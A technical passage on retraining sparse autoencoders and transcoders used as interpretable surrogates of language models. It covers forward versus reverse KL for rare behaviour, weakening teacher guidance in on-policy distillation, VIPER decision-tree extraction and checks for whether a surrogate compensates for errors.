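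#### Rare behaviour and the direction of KL

The choice of KL direction affects which parts of the original's behaviour the spliced model recovers. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that a student trained with reverse KL lost much of its teacher's variety. The teacher's predictions had high entropy at 18.5% of positions, compared with 6.8% for the student's. To correct this, they add a forward KL term where the teacher's entropy is high.

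Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested rare behaviour more directly. They trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, which the students almost never did. After 42 steps of distillation, forward KL had raised the students' rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 percentage points.

This happens because reverse KL pushes a token up in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. If the teacher makes the error with probability 0.2 and the student with probability 0.0007, the initial push is about fifty times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL. Li and colleagues caution that this calculation doesn't predict the speed of learning well. With five times as many steps, three of eight students trained with reverse KL did acquire the error.

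A surrogate should copy its teacher's errors, which most users of distillation want to avoid, because a spliced model that makes fewer mistakes than the original also misrepresents it. If splicing has almost eliminated the word "Wait" from a reasoning model's text, reverse KL might restore it very slowly. Forward KL, or a mixture of the two, is safer, and in the list experiment a mixture with 5% forward KL was enough to pass on the behaviour. Li and colleagues also found that greedy outputs from some students didn't show the inherited error, so tests for rare behaviour should use sampled text.

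### When the original's guidance weakens

The original model can respond to any text, but its answers are more useful on some texts than on others. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and assigned less probability to its top token. That probability stayed much higher on the teacher's own text. Gains from training grew as the length limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and declined at 39,000.

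Their remedy rewards the student for tokens after which the teacher is more confident. That raised a 7-billion-parameter student's scores by 2.57 points on average, but it would be a mistake for a surrogate, because it trains the spliced model to prefer contexts that the original doesn't. The original model's prediction is still the correct target when its confidence is low. The only problem is that the surrogate may learn little of use from such text, so it is better to start with short rollouts and lengthen them as the surrogate improves.

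Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Correcting or Continuing?* what can happen when most of the training text is wrong. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, using only problems that the student often failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. The same software raised another student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems.

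The size of the harm is uncertain, because the main benchmark had only 30 problems and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −20, −6.7 and 0 points. The two settings also used different models and problems. Yang and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. The teacher may continue the error after a wrong step, and a student trained to match it there would learn to do the same.

Positions after an error are not harmful in themselves, since a spliced model should continue errors as the original would. But training on them can't teach the surrogate to avoid the first error. It can learn that from the position where the spliced model chose the wrong token, because the text before it was still correct. Training only on failed rollouts makes such positions rare among thousands of later tokens. A better mix includes successful rollouts and cuts failed ones soon after the first wrong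 step.

Xing and colleagues offer two further remedies. They apply the reverse KL to a sampled token only with probability min(*P*/*Q*, 1), which excludes most tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and use forward KL for the rest. They also start some responses with text from the teacher, much as DAgger lets the expert make some choices. On mathematics problems, a student trained with the full method averaged 49.9%, compared with 46.8% for ordinary on-policy distillation. A good surrogate should need these remedies less than a small student does, because the spliced model shares most of its weights with the original.

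### Decision trees trained in the same way

Researchers have used DAgger to make interpretable copies of neural networks, though not of language models. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained decision trees to imitate networks that play games and balance poles. Its algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger's loop, with the tree as the learner and the network as the expert.

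VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state *s* is the gap between the expected reward if the network acts and the reward after the worst possible action:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

In this formula, *Q* is an expected reward, not the spliced model's distribution. Bastani and colleagues use two simple policies to show why such weights are needed. Counting disagreements with the expert would select the first policy, which disagrees in only one state but earns nothing, over the second, which disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

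The weights made the trees much smaller. For perfect play in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and ordinary DAgger needed 7,967. The theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to trees, because their training loss isn't convex. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted tree performs poorly if no tree can approximate the network well. Similarly, more rounds of retraining would not help a surrogate with too few active features.

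Weighting tokens by how much they affect the answer could help surrogates too, since a few digits or negations often decide it. One measure of a flip's harm is the drop in the original model's success rate when it continues from the spliced model's token instead of its own. Measuring this takes many extra rollouts, so it is practical only for a sample of flips.

VIPER's results also show that a surrogate can match a network's score with a different strategy, and that ordinary play may not reveal the difference. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree earned the maximum reward in all 50 test games, as the network had. A formal verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position.

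### Does retraining make the surrogate a worse description?

The main objection to retraining on generated text is that the surrogate may learn to compensate for errors in ways that the original model doesn't use. The transcoder that multiplies by 2.5 is an example involving several surrogates. A single surrogate trained to match the output distribution can do something similar. As Braun and colleagues explain, it might learn a feature that exploits a later-layer transformation that the original model never uses, or uses for something else.

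Their measurements support the concern. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with similar effects on the loss:

| Training target | Active features per token | Added cross-entropy (nats) | Error at later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69 | 0.145 | Low |
| Output probabilities | 28 | 0.144 | Much higher |
| Output probabilities and activations at later layers | 37 | 0.125 | Close to the first SAE's in the last layers |

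The SAE trained only to match the original model's outputs made equally good predictions, but activations in later layers differed much more from the original activations. Adding a penalty for that difference removed most of it but required a few more active features. This penalty is worth including when retraining uses output KL. The measurements used ordinary web text, so the error at later layers needs to be measured again on rollouts.

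Karvonen's results suggest that KL fine-tuning can work without changing a surrogate much. Several repairs gave similar gains, but the gains were not additive when the repairs were combined. A very small correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the full benefit. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs share one easily corrected error. But a small change in weights can still alter how a feature affects later layers, so the results are only indirect evidence against compensation.

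#### Checks before and after

Any further training changes a surrogate's features somewhat, so each check needs a control surrogate that trains for just as long on its old data. The researcher then compares the retrained surrogate and the control with the surrogate as it was before retraining.

| Check | Sign of compensation |
|---|---|
| Splice each surrogate alone into the original model and measure KL on fixed text | KL rises, although KL with all surrogates spliced has fallen |
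| Compare each transcoder's output with MLP(*x̃*), or each SAE's with *x̃* | Local error rises while output KL falls |
| Compare activations above the splice with the original's on the same text | The difference grows while output KL falls |
| Match features before and after retraining | Many more features lack a match than in the control |
| Change features in the original model and compare the effects with the surrogate's predictions | Predictions become less accurate |

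The first and simplest check is to splice in the surrogate alone. A surrogate that has learned to correct errors from lower layers does so even when there are none. In the invented example, the compensating transcoder then outputs 2.5 instead of 2.0, while the one trained on MLP(*x̃*) stays correct.

For the feature check, Cho and colleagues' method works well. It pairs each feature with at most one in the other surrogate to maximise total similarity, and counts a pair as shared if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Similar vectors don't guarantee the same meaning, because the encoder may have changed, so the researcher should also compare the passages that activate each feature most strongly. A new feature that is active only in the spliced model's rollouts may represent an artefact of the surrogates rather than anything in the original model.

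Retraining can raise or lower scores on standard tests of features. In Karvonen's experiments, KL fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at isolating known concepts in single features and at changing one fact without disturbing related ones, but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. In Quirke and colleagues' experiments, ordinary transcoders' scores for finding concepts changed by at most 1.7 points at the four layers tested. Neither study retrained on generated text, so these results don't show what DAgger or on-policy distillation would do.

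The perturbation tests matter most for claims about mechanisms. They should use the same features and prompts before and after retraining, with perhaps half the prompts from ordinary text and half from rollouts. If predictions improve on the rollouts and stay accurate on ordinary text, retraining has extended the description to new contexts. If predictions get worse on both while the generated text improves, the surrogate is compensating for its errors.

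A surrogate that compensates can still be useful to someone who only wants an inspectable model that writes well, because its features do cause the spliced model's behaviour. However, its explanations apply to the spliced model, not the original. A researcher who needs to explain the original can return to the version before retraining, or retrain with MLP(*x̃*) as the target, which improves generation less.
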